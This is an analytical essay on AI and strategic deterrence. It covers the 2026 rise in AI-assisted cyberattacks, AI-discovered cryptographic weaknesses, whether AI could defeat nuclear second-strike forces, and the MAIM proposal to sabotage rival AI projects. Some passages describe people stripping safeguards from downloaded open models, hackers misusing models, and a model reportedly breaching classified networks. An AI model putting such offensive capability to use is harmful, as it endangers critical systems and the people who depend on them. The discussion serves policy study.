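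On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks across many sectors. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the NCSC found that attackers were combining penetration-testing tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, and that some of them broke into systems or knocked services offline. None of the vulnerabilities was new, but attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the tools often try lists of weak passwords on systems they find online, and can find within minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

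Japan's figures rose more steeply, but the cause is less clear. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the whole of the previous fiscal year it received 1,256, or between three and four a day. Many of the recent breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator counted breaches of all kinds, and a single attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* reports that one ransomware attack on a Japanese cloud company disabled services for 495 clients. One of them, a frozen-food distributor, had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners.

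The American targets were more sensitive. On 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to attack critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* adds that intruders had got into an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. Officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China and thought they had used Artex. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. If the officials are right, a major power's hackers used the same free tool as a bank thief.

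Most of these attackers were exploiting long-neglected weaknesses faster than before, but AI also finds flaws that nobody knew about. The NCSC had predicted that AI-assisted discovery of such flaws would probably be the most significant development in cyber threats up to 2027. In late October 2026, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped find in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* mentions both this episode and the NCSC's forecast that AI-enabled attacks will probably hit British critical infrastructure by 2028.

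Disabling a power grid on the morning of an invasion is much harder than stealing customer data. An army planning such an attack needs access to particular control systems, knowledge of the machinery they run, and confidence that the access will still work at the chosen hour. So although cyber weapons take no time to produce, integrating them into a strategic operation and gaining confidence in them still take time.

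### Weaknesses in cryptography

The encryption that protects payments, messages and software updates relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use.

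A mathematical weakness may make a code easier to break without making it practical to break, so an attacker might still have a lot of work to do. But the attacker can test the method in private by encrypting a message and trying to break it, so Fearon's point about untestable weapons doesn't apply here. Threats are also of little use against this kind of attack, because someone can decrypt intercepted messages without leaving a trace.

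The remedy is to replace the vulnerable algorithms with post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These rest on different mathematics and don't share the newly found weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. NCSC (2026) still advises organisations to complete the highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, and its timetable for the whole migration runs to 2035. Whitehouse considers this fast enough and says 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

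Much of the remaining work involves physical equipment. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has told the owners of national security systems to speed up immediately and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that the components a device uses to check that its software is genuine may be difficult or impossible for owners to update. The attacker could face a shorter delay than the defender, because a working attack would be software that anyone who obtained it could copy, while the defence has to wait for new equipment.

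The new standards could also have flaws. In late November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them. Experts say it falls far short of breaking either one in practice, but the NSA wants new systems to be able to change algorithms again if necessary.

### How soon weaker attackers catch up

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. The lag matters because the developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and shut down accounts, but once people have downloaded an open model, they can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. They don't need to be able to build one themselves. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have adapted and retrained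 open models for their own intelligence needs. An FBI official quoted in Open Source For You's *FBI Flags Open Source AI As Emerging Cyber Threat* has warned that offensive abilities are no longer confined to the leading closed systems.

Defenders therefore have about half a year after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model before anyone can use it without supervision. They can use that time to search their own systems with the better model and fix what they find. If the developer gives them access before the public release, they gain a few more months. That is enough time to fix most software but not to replace much hardware. A capability that reached the public in a closed model in December 2026 would arrive in open models around June or July 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish their migration at about that time, and the NCSC's first deadline is three and a half years later.

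The estimate applies only roughly to cryptography, because Epoch measured cyber capability in general and the ability to find new mathematics may spread more slowly. The models that found the weaknesses are also unreleased, so their abilities could take longer than seven months to reach open models. But two companies made such discoveries independently, which suggests that a third could do the same without stealing anything.

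Defenders have no head start against the most common attacks. A cheap model can already try weak passwords on thousands of systems, and criminals can use some closed models through stolen or resold access.

### What restrained the attackers

There is little sign that the prospect of punishment restrained the hackers of autumn 2026. The record is biased because it leaves out anyone who decided not to attack, but it does show why threats had so little force.

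The first difficulty was attribution, or establishing who was responsible. The hacker CrowdStrike traced in South Korea was careless, asking Claude to write a résumé that gave an age of 26, a Chinese university and a home city. Even so, The Korea Times reported that the hacker's identity remained unconfirmed, and a man who answered a phone number from the report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the hacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. Lim warned against blaming China just because a hacker used a Chinese tool, since people anywhere can download one.

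Even a confident identification may not lead to an arrest. Japan and South Korea have passed new laws in response to recent breaches, but The Straits Times judges them inadequate when the hackers are abroad. Experts told the paper that most of the attackers wanted money. The experts had seen no evidence at that stage of direct state involvement, so there was no government to threaten. There were also many potential attackers, and arresting one would not take a free tool away from the others.

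States are easier to threaten, but they often act below the level that would bring a serious response. Britain and the European Union's members blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded. According to Boston 25 News, the head of the NCSC says Russia deliberately keeps such campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict. It may well do so because it fears war. If so, deterrence limits how bad the attacks become but doesn't prevent them.

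A simple calculation shows why cheap attacks are hard to deter by punishment. A criminal who cares only about money will attack a target if

s × g > c + p × F,

where s is the chance of success, g the gain from success, c the cost of trying, p the chance of being caught and F the cost of the penalty to the criminal. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $10,000 and 2% of attempts succeed, so each attempt brings in $200 on average. If an attempt takes $1,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time, it isn't worth making. If AI cuts the cost to $20, it is. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught per attempt, only a penalty worth more than $180,000 would tip the balance back. But if better passwords and fewer exposed systems cut the success rate to 0.1%, each attempt brings in $10 and loses money even if the police never catch anyone. The numbers are invented, but the advantage of defence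 is that it works without knowing who the attacker is.

The real cases fit this reasoning, although nobody has run a controlled comparison. Two of the South Korean banks detected hacking attempts and confirmed no leaks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The centre says existing security measures work against AI-powered attacks as well as conventional ones. It recommends keeping devices up to date, limiting administrator access and backing up important data.

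A defence can stop attacks without deterring them. A criminal whose software scans the whole internet for almost nothing will try even a well-protected bank, where the attack is likely to fail. Defenders therefore have to keep up their protection indefinitely and can't count on fewer attacks. Hwang Suk-jin, an expert quoted in The Korea Times, warned that the first bank breaches might have been a test for larger attacks using the stolen information.

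Ordinary defence also takes time to build. A company can change its passwords within days, but energy companies run many older systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet. Some of these can't support modern security controls, so protecting them may mean replacing the equipment.

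## Whether existing nuclear deterrence already covers the threat

The gravest danger from AI in the hands of a state is that the state could use it to conquer or dominate its rivals. Some analysts think nuclear weapons already deter this, so nobody needs to build a new deterrent. Their argument has three premises: nuclear-armed states can already punish an attempt at conquest, AI cannot reliably take that ability away, and leaders know this. If all three hold, states need no more time to establish deterrence against this danger, and it hardly matters how fast AI improves.

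James Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues supports the first premise with the case of North Korea. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear forces now make it quite safe from invasion, because they could destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating the attacker's army. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome.

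Economic growth from AI would do little to change this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still have little ability to coerce it. The serious disagreement is about the second premise.

### What a disarming attack would require

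Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, described three ways to remove a rival's secure second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disable the command networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy, and an attacker would have to destroy all of them, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect the disturbance caused by a steel hull, and satellite radar that might pick up a faint wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarines the sensors found. But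 Winter-Levy says that watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and that navies could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon notes that if submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

AI is better suited to finding the truck-mounted missiles that Russia and China use. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a recognition system. In most published models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher could be, so shrinking that area also saves warheads. A defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy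 launchers or making the real ones drive faster, and it doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to do so.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear deterrent, and the hardest to assess. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that the American network has more than 200 separate systems. Hackers might delay the order to retaliate long enough for missiles to destroy the launchers. But states run several networks on different software, and some have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to launch. The Soviet Union had Dead Hand, a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed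 the national leadership.

A perfect missile defence looks harder still. It would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit every warhead in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help to identify decoys if it had reliable data on them, but rivals can falsify that data by staging misleading missile tests. A state could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, and Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs.

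More intelligence would not remove all these obstacles. If a general chooses a direction of attack by tossing coins in private, an AI can't predict the choice because it lacks the information. An attacker also can't rehearse a disarming strike, and this includes the cyber part, because testing malware on a rival's real command network could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a more general argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Lin (2025) explains it in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, extra sensors cannot give a commander complete knowledge of a battlefield, for two reasons. Some of the data will be false, and the data alone can't show which parts to distrust. The computation required also grows faster than the available computing power, because the computer has to reconcile each new report with all the others.

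Lin points out that the result about computation applies only to the worst case. Many real situations may be easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing than an exact one. This weakens Geist's argument considerably, because an attacker only has to solve the case it faces. But the defender can make that case harder with decoys and false signals, and can test them against its own forces, which it knows better than the attacker does.

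### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a country has N warheads and a first strike destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average N(1 − p) warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is p^N. With 100 warheads and p = 0.95, about five survive on average, and the chance that none does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The attacker would need p = 0.993 for an even chance of destroying all 100, and p = 0.9999 for a 99% chance.

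The table compares this case with three variations. The last column uses the break-even formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, again with invented values of 100 for the damage from retaliation and 1 for the cost of the strike.

| Case | Average number of warheads that hit back | Chance that none does | Prize at which attacking breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent warheads, p = 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | about 17,000 |
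| The same, with missile defence stopping 90% of survivors | 0.5 | 61% | 67 |
| The same, with a 10% chance that one flaw blocks all launch orders | 4.5 | 10.5% | about 860 |
| 100 warheads on five submarines, each sunk with probability 0.95 | 5 | 77% | 31 |

A first strike and a missile defence can be much more dangerous together than either is alone. A defence that stops 90% of incoming warheads would almost never stop all 100 warheads in an arsenal, but it would have a good chance of stopping every warhead if a first strike had left only a few.

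In the last two cases, the warheads do not fail independently. Warheads share submarines, software and chains of command, so a single weakness can disable many of them at once. The average number that hit back does not reveal this danger. The flaw in the command system hardly changes that average, but it makes a completely successful attack about 18 times as likely. Putting the warheads on five submarines leaves the average at exactly five but makes a completely successful attack more likely than not.

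Having several kinds of nuclear force protects a country against a weakness shared by all weapons of one kind, which is one reason the United States keeps submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Britain has only submarines, so it lacks this protection. Attackers have shared weaknesses too, because a deception that fools their targeting software once may fool it everywhere. They also can't be sure that a flaw they found last year still exists.

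The formula treats one surviving warhead as equally bad as a hundred, but strategists disagree about whether it should. Most academic theorists think a handful of nuclear explosions would be so devastating that the exact number hardly matters. A summary of the interview by Luisa Rodriguez likewise concludes that even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the stakes unchanged. The "damage limitation" approach, which has long been US policy, treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could give a state more coercive power by making its threats to escalate more believable, even if a disarming strike remained uncertain. Which view is right depends on what a particular leader would risk, which no calculation can settle.

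### The case that AI could break the deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might overturn the nuclear balance. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which new weapons subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which one state escapes nuclear retaliation and can control the rest. Sensors that reveal submarines, AI that locates every mobile launcher, or an effective missile shield could each contribute to a monopoly, and so could inventions nobody has thought of yet. Even a tenfold acceleration of AI development would fit a decade of progress into a year. Superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so a rival might have to answer several new weapons at once.

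The paper lists these weapons but doesn't show that anyone could build them. It also notes that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield project of the Cold War, proved unfeasible despite heavy investment. One weapon on the list, a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions, could equally help a defender hide its missiles.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, building more missiles will always defeat the defence. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leading country in AI. That country could then afford a large constellation of radar satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines,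 and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral taboo against one.

Pimpale's cost figures support a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending and administration for 21–22%. If AI eliminated both, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove roughly 70–80% of production costs. Pimpale expects components to become cheaper too, which is plausible for specialised parts whose price mostly reflects design and testing. But a tenfold cut would only make a $10 million interceptor as cheap as the missile, and his example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut.

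Pimpale also assumes that the lagging state's costs stay the same. The best open models are currently only months behind the best closed ones, so a rival could soon make many of the same savings. A fast takeoff could turn that lead of months into a very large gap in ability. His argument therefore depends on the speed of the takeoff as much as on the price of satellites.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, takes an intermediate position, arguing that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. The post adds that, without a strike, an attacker could weaken a rival by salami slicing or use AI to manipulate its leaders into not retaliating. Fearon accepts that highly effective mind control would defeat nuclear deterrence, but he considers it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities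 believe whatever its owner wants. Salami slicing is harder to dismiss because it needs no new invention.

### Whether countermeasures could arrive in time

Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. The type of advance also matters. Rivals can see a country launching satellites or filling the ocean with sensors, and they have years to respond. But they may see nothing when AI improves the analysis of data that the country already collects. A state could then lose the concealment of its mobile launchers without knowing it.

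Countermeasures also vary in speed. Crews can change their routes and reduce their radio use almost immediately, while dummy launchers might take months to field. A new class of submarine can take more than a decade, as the American Columbia programme has.

The defender is exposed if it takes longer to respond to a breakthrough than the attacker takes to turn it into a war plan that the attacker's leaders trust. To use invented numbers, suppose the attacker needs 24 months. A defender that takes 12 months to notice the breakthrough and 6 more to deploy decoys has six months to spare. If only new submarines would help, and they take ten years to build, the defender is exposed for nine years. If AI cut the attacker's preparation to 6 months, even the defender with decoys would be exposed for a year. A fast takeoff would be dangerous because it could shorten the attacker's preparation while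 the defender's shipyards worked at their usual pace.

A gap of this kind probably existed during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to research that Winter-Levy cites, the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, the United States could never have carried out a splendid first strike, which would have required destroying the rest of the Soviet arsenal too. A state can therefore still deter an attack while one part of its nuclear force is temporarily vulnerable, but it depends more on its other weapons. The danger is much greater if the same AI advance exposes those as well.

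Pimpale agrees that a threatened state could protect itself for a while by adding silos, submarines and launchers and raising its alert level. He thinks this strategy would eventually fail because the leader has lower costs. If he is right, a state should use the time these measures provide to start on slower ones. Some quick measures are dangerous. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) that states might let launcher crews decide when to fire, or remove steps from the retaliation procedure, either of which would make an accidental launch more likely.

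In the interview, Winter-Levy cited an estimate that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. He and Lalwani spoke in November 2025, before most of the recent acceleration in AI, and Lalwani said a fast takeoff could substantially change the calculation. Without a fast takeoff, countermeasures seem likely to keep pace for a large nuclear power with several kinds of force, because it can respond cheaply and an attacker needs near certainty of success. Command systems give less reason for confidence, because both the breakthrough and the attack could be software.

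### What leaders believe

Deterrence also depends on leaders' beliefs, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' expectations of AI matter more for stability than the rate of progress. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it can retaliate. That doubt could lead the state to attack early even if its forces were still safe.

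Doubt can also restrain the attacker. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report locating every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would risk the country's survival on it. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely for this reason. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. This makes the third premise the least secure. Leaders probably understand the danger of attacking a nuclear power but may not trust their own deterrent to survive.

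### Threats that nuclear weapons do not deter

Even a perfectly secure arsenal protects only the countries that have one and any allies they would risk nuclear war to defend, and it protects them mainly against threats to their survival. Threatening nuclear war over a stolen database or a brief power cut would not be believable. Fearon expects AI to help states seize or defend territory that matters less to a nuclear opponent, and he notes that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

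An AI-enabled attack that destroyed a country's power grid and water supply would be a harder case. Fearon says a nuclear state can answer coercion over matters that are important enough by raising the risk of nuclear war. But the state would first have to know whom to threaten, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted attacks to be harder to trace. Nuclear threats are even less useful against criminals and terrorists, or against accidents, which nobody chooses to cause.

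Nuclear threats are also poorly suited to stopping a rival from developing superintelligence. A country training a model has not attacked anyone, and it can retaliate if it has nuclear weapons. The state making the threat would be risking its own cities over a danger that might never arrive. But if it waited for proof that the AI could disarm it, it might no longer be able to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM for this purpose, as a supplement to nuclear deterrence.

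## What deterrence requires, tested on the threat to sabotage rival AI projects

MAIM starts from the premise that a rival racing towards superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of its AI, and may be able to dominate them all if it keeps control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) conclude that other states will disable the project before either happens, and that a government that expects this has less reason to begin. This is mostly deterrence by denial, since the sabotage is meant to make the project fail.

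### The proposal

The possible responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis sees two reasons to start with milder steps. They give the rival a chance to back down, and they let the attacker learn whether more is needed. Wider hostilities would shift the aim from denial to punishment, because they would hurt the rival even if its AI project survived.

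To keep the arrangement stable, governments would also tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how far they would escalate. They would not harden their data centres, and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would let rivals inspect the data centres, perhaps using AI inspectors that could check for forbidden work without revealing commercial secrets.

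The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which both nuclear superpowers have a secure second strike. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but MAIM requires attacking a rival's AI project before it is finished. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation.

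Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work: a clear red line, attacks that are easy to see, certainty about who launched them, forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that almost surely succeeds, weapons that are hard to lose control of, and a shared understanding of all this. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of these and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. They argue that sabotage comes before the danger matures, so it needs no surviving second strike, and that the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want it to hold off destabilising projects only for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

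The reply settles the question of a second strike, but not those of red lines, visibility, the chance of success or mutual understanding. These matter at least as much to a state that has to act before it is harmed.

### Whether any state has adopted it

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a description of the position great powers are already in and as a policy to improve that position. Hendrycks and Schmidt make a weaker claim in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expect MAIM to become the default regime as nations recognize the possibility.

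No government is publicly known to have adopted MAIM. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead calls it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race, as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). An executive order that November compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the president. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in MAIM's terms. He says most reports on official Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

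One American proposal aims to deter the attacks that MAIM depends on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, recommends a national deterrence strategy to fill "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". The strategy would aim to deter the theft and sabotage of American AI, with sanctions and diplomatic penalties among the responses.

Secret plans may well exist, but they can't deter a rival that doesn't suspect them.

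### The seven conditions

Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, which the table applies to MAIM. The times are rough estimates, not published figures, and assume that governments start immediately and cooperate where necessary.

| Condition | In place in December 2026 | Still missing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival can't take the unwanted step without crossing the red line | A proposed line at intelligence recursion | A line that also catches nearly automated research | 6–12 months |
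| The deterrer can monitor the line | Espionage and satellite images | Inspections inside data centres and laboratories | 2–5 years |
| The deterrer can communicate the line | US–Chinese government talks on AI | A stated limit on AI research | Weeks to announce, 1–2 years to reach a shared understanding |
| The deterrer is able to respond | Hackers, agents and missiles | Confidence that sabotage would stop a project | Months for limited sabotage, unknown for a lasting halt |
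| The deterrer is willing to respond | Routine cyber operations | Any record of acting against an AI project | Several years, or one crisis |
| The cost outweighs the gain | AI industries that a rival would hate to lose | A high enough chance of successful sabotage | Depends on the ability to respond |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Governments that heed ordinary threats | Leaders who take this threat seriously | 1–3 years |

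### A line the rival cannot avoid

Hendrycks and Khoja put the red line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI does research fully autonomously. A rival could stop just short of that and still gain most of the advantage. If AI does a share f of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. It goes 20 times as fast at 95% automation and 100 times as fast at 99%. These are upper limits, because AI work takes time. At either level, people would still be doing some of the research, so the rival would not have crossed the red line.

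Abecassis adds that AI abilities tend to advance together. A model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and its developers can extend its abilities after finishing and testing it. A line broad enough to cover every dangerous project would therefore also cover a lot of ordinary commercial work.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the same inspections could support earlier lines with wider margins. That seems right, but it is a reason to choose an earlier line now. Experts could probably draft one within a year, using limits on computing power, but it would be harder to get a government that intends to win the race to accept it.

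### Monitoring and the circularity problem

Outsiders can find a large data centre much more easily than they can learn what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate this difficulty.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to detect when a rival has crossed the line, and it must be able to detect this before it can threaten to respond with sabotage. He thinks states can escape the circle only by threatening something other than dangerous AI projects, such as harmless ones or assets unrelated to AI. States have reason to resist such blackmail, and any inspections they agreed to under it would need very careful checking.

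A threat can also break this circle without good monitoring if the threatened government fears being attacked by mistake. Suppose a government knows its own AI projects are harmless, but sees a 10% chance each year that a nervous rival will sabotage them anyway, at a cost of $20 billion. Its expected loss is $2 billion a year, so it would gain by accepting inspections that cost $500 million a year in lost secrets and delays. If the chance were only 1%, the expected loss would be $200 million and the government would refuse. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the state that wants inspections has to look ready to attack on weak evidence.

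In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry about that readiness. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity because neither can tell when its rival's AI has become critically dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would reduce the danger through graduated responses and verification.

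They are right that MAIM doesn't create the fear. But verification would arrive last, and until then states would have to rely on spies, talks and the lower rungs of the ladder. The risk of a mistaken attack is therefore highest while states are building the regime. An attack on a harmless project could also persuade its owner to hide the next one.

### Communicating the line

A government can announce a red line in one speech, but making sure that a rival understands it takes longer. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that the line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work despite using imprecise words like "reasonable". Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one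 of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is still more cautious than it would be if nobody ever responded.

In these examples, unlike in AI research, everyone would recognise the extreme case. A nationwide power cut is obvious within minutes, and radar operators can see an aircraft cross a border. A project approaching recursion may look much like the company's work a month earlier. The fact that rivals have left the power grid alone is also weak evidence that deterrence works, since they may have had other reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations.

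They suggest that, if talks fail, early sabotage could itself serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line. This conflicts with their claim that sabotage can deter even if no one can trace it. If a training run fails and the victim can't tell whether the cause was sabotage or a software fault, it has received no warning. If it can tell and knows who did it, the attacker loses its anonymity and may face retaliation. A private admission through diplomats might solve this, but the attacker would have to trust the victim not to make it public.

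The United States and China do have a channel for such talks. In September 2026, *Guardrails for the machine age*, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, described government dialogues on AI between the two countries that began in Geneva, and a shared position that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The newspaper urged the two presidents to go further and agree on strict containment of self-improving models. The position on nuclear weapons does not restrict any AI project, so the two countries still have to negotiate those restrictions, which is harder.

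### The ability to stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI development very vulnerable. The most advanced projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a determined state. Developers measure a model's performance throughout training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites and may differ from one operator to another, so defenders could probably interrupt an attack before it reached most of the hardware. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits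 are a small sample, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. Rehman and colleagues say that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Delay may be enough if the saboteur is close behind. A country that leads by six months and loses six months to sabotage no longer has a lead. Such a delay would help China, whose best open models are only months behind the best closed American ones, but it would do little for Russia, which has no comparable AI industry that could catch up. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a rival's model is also a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap without destroying anything.

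AI is also changing what hackers can do. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model got into almost all of their classified systems within hours. If a model can do that to classified networks, commercial data centres are probably vulnerable too. But the leading country has the best models and can use them to find and repair its own weaknesses, while the country that most wants to sabotage it will usually have weaker tools.

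### What the attacks of 2026 showed

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking, payments and other services failed across the region. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls the strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure and says it is highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites deliberately.

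The buildings proved easy to disable and slow to restore. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that such sites are hard to hide and that their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Within two days it said recovery in the Emirates was progressing. But in September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites in both countries were still offline. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, Amazon had no timetable for recovery after six months.

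The service as a whole survived much better than the buildings. Amazon groups its data centres so that others can take over when one fails, and it told customers to move their work to other regions. AP described the disruption as localised and limited. A large AI developer could move some of its work in the same way, though less easily if a training run needed most of its chips in one place. An attacker would therefore have to hit many sites repeatedly to stop a project with spare capacity elsewhere.

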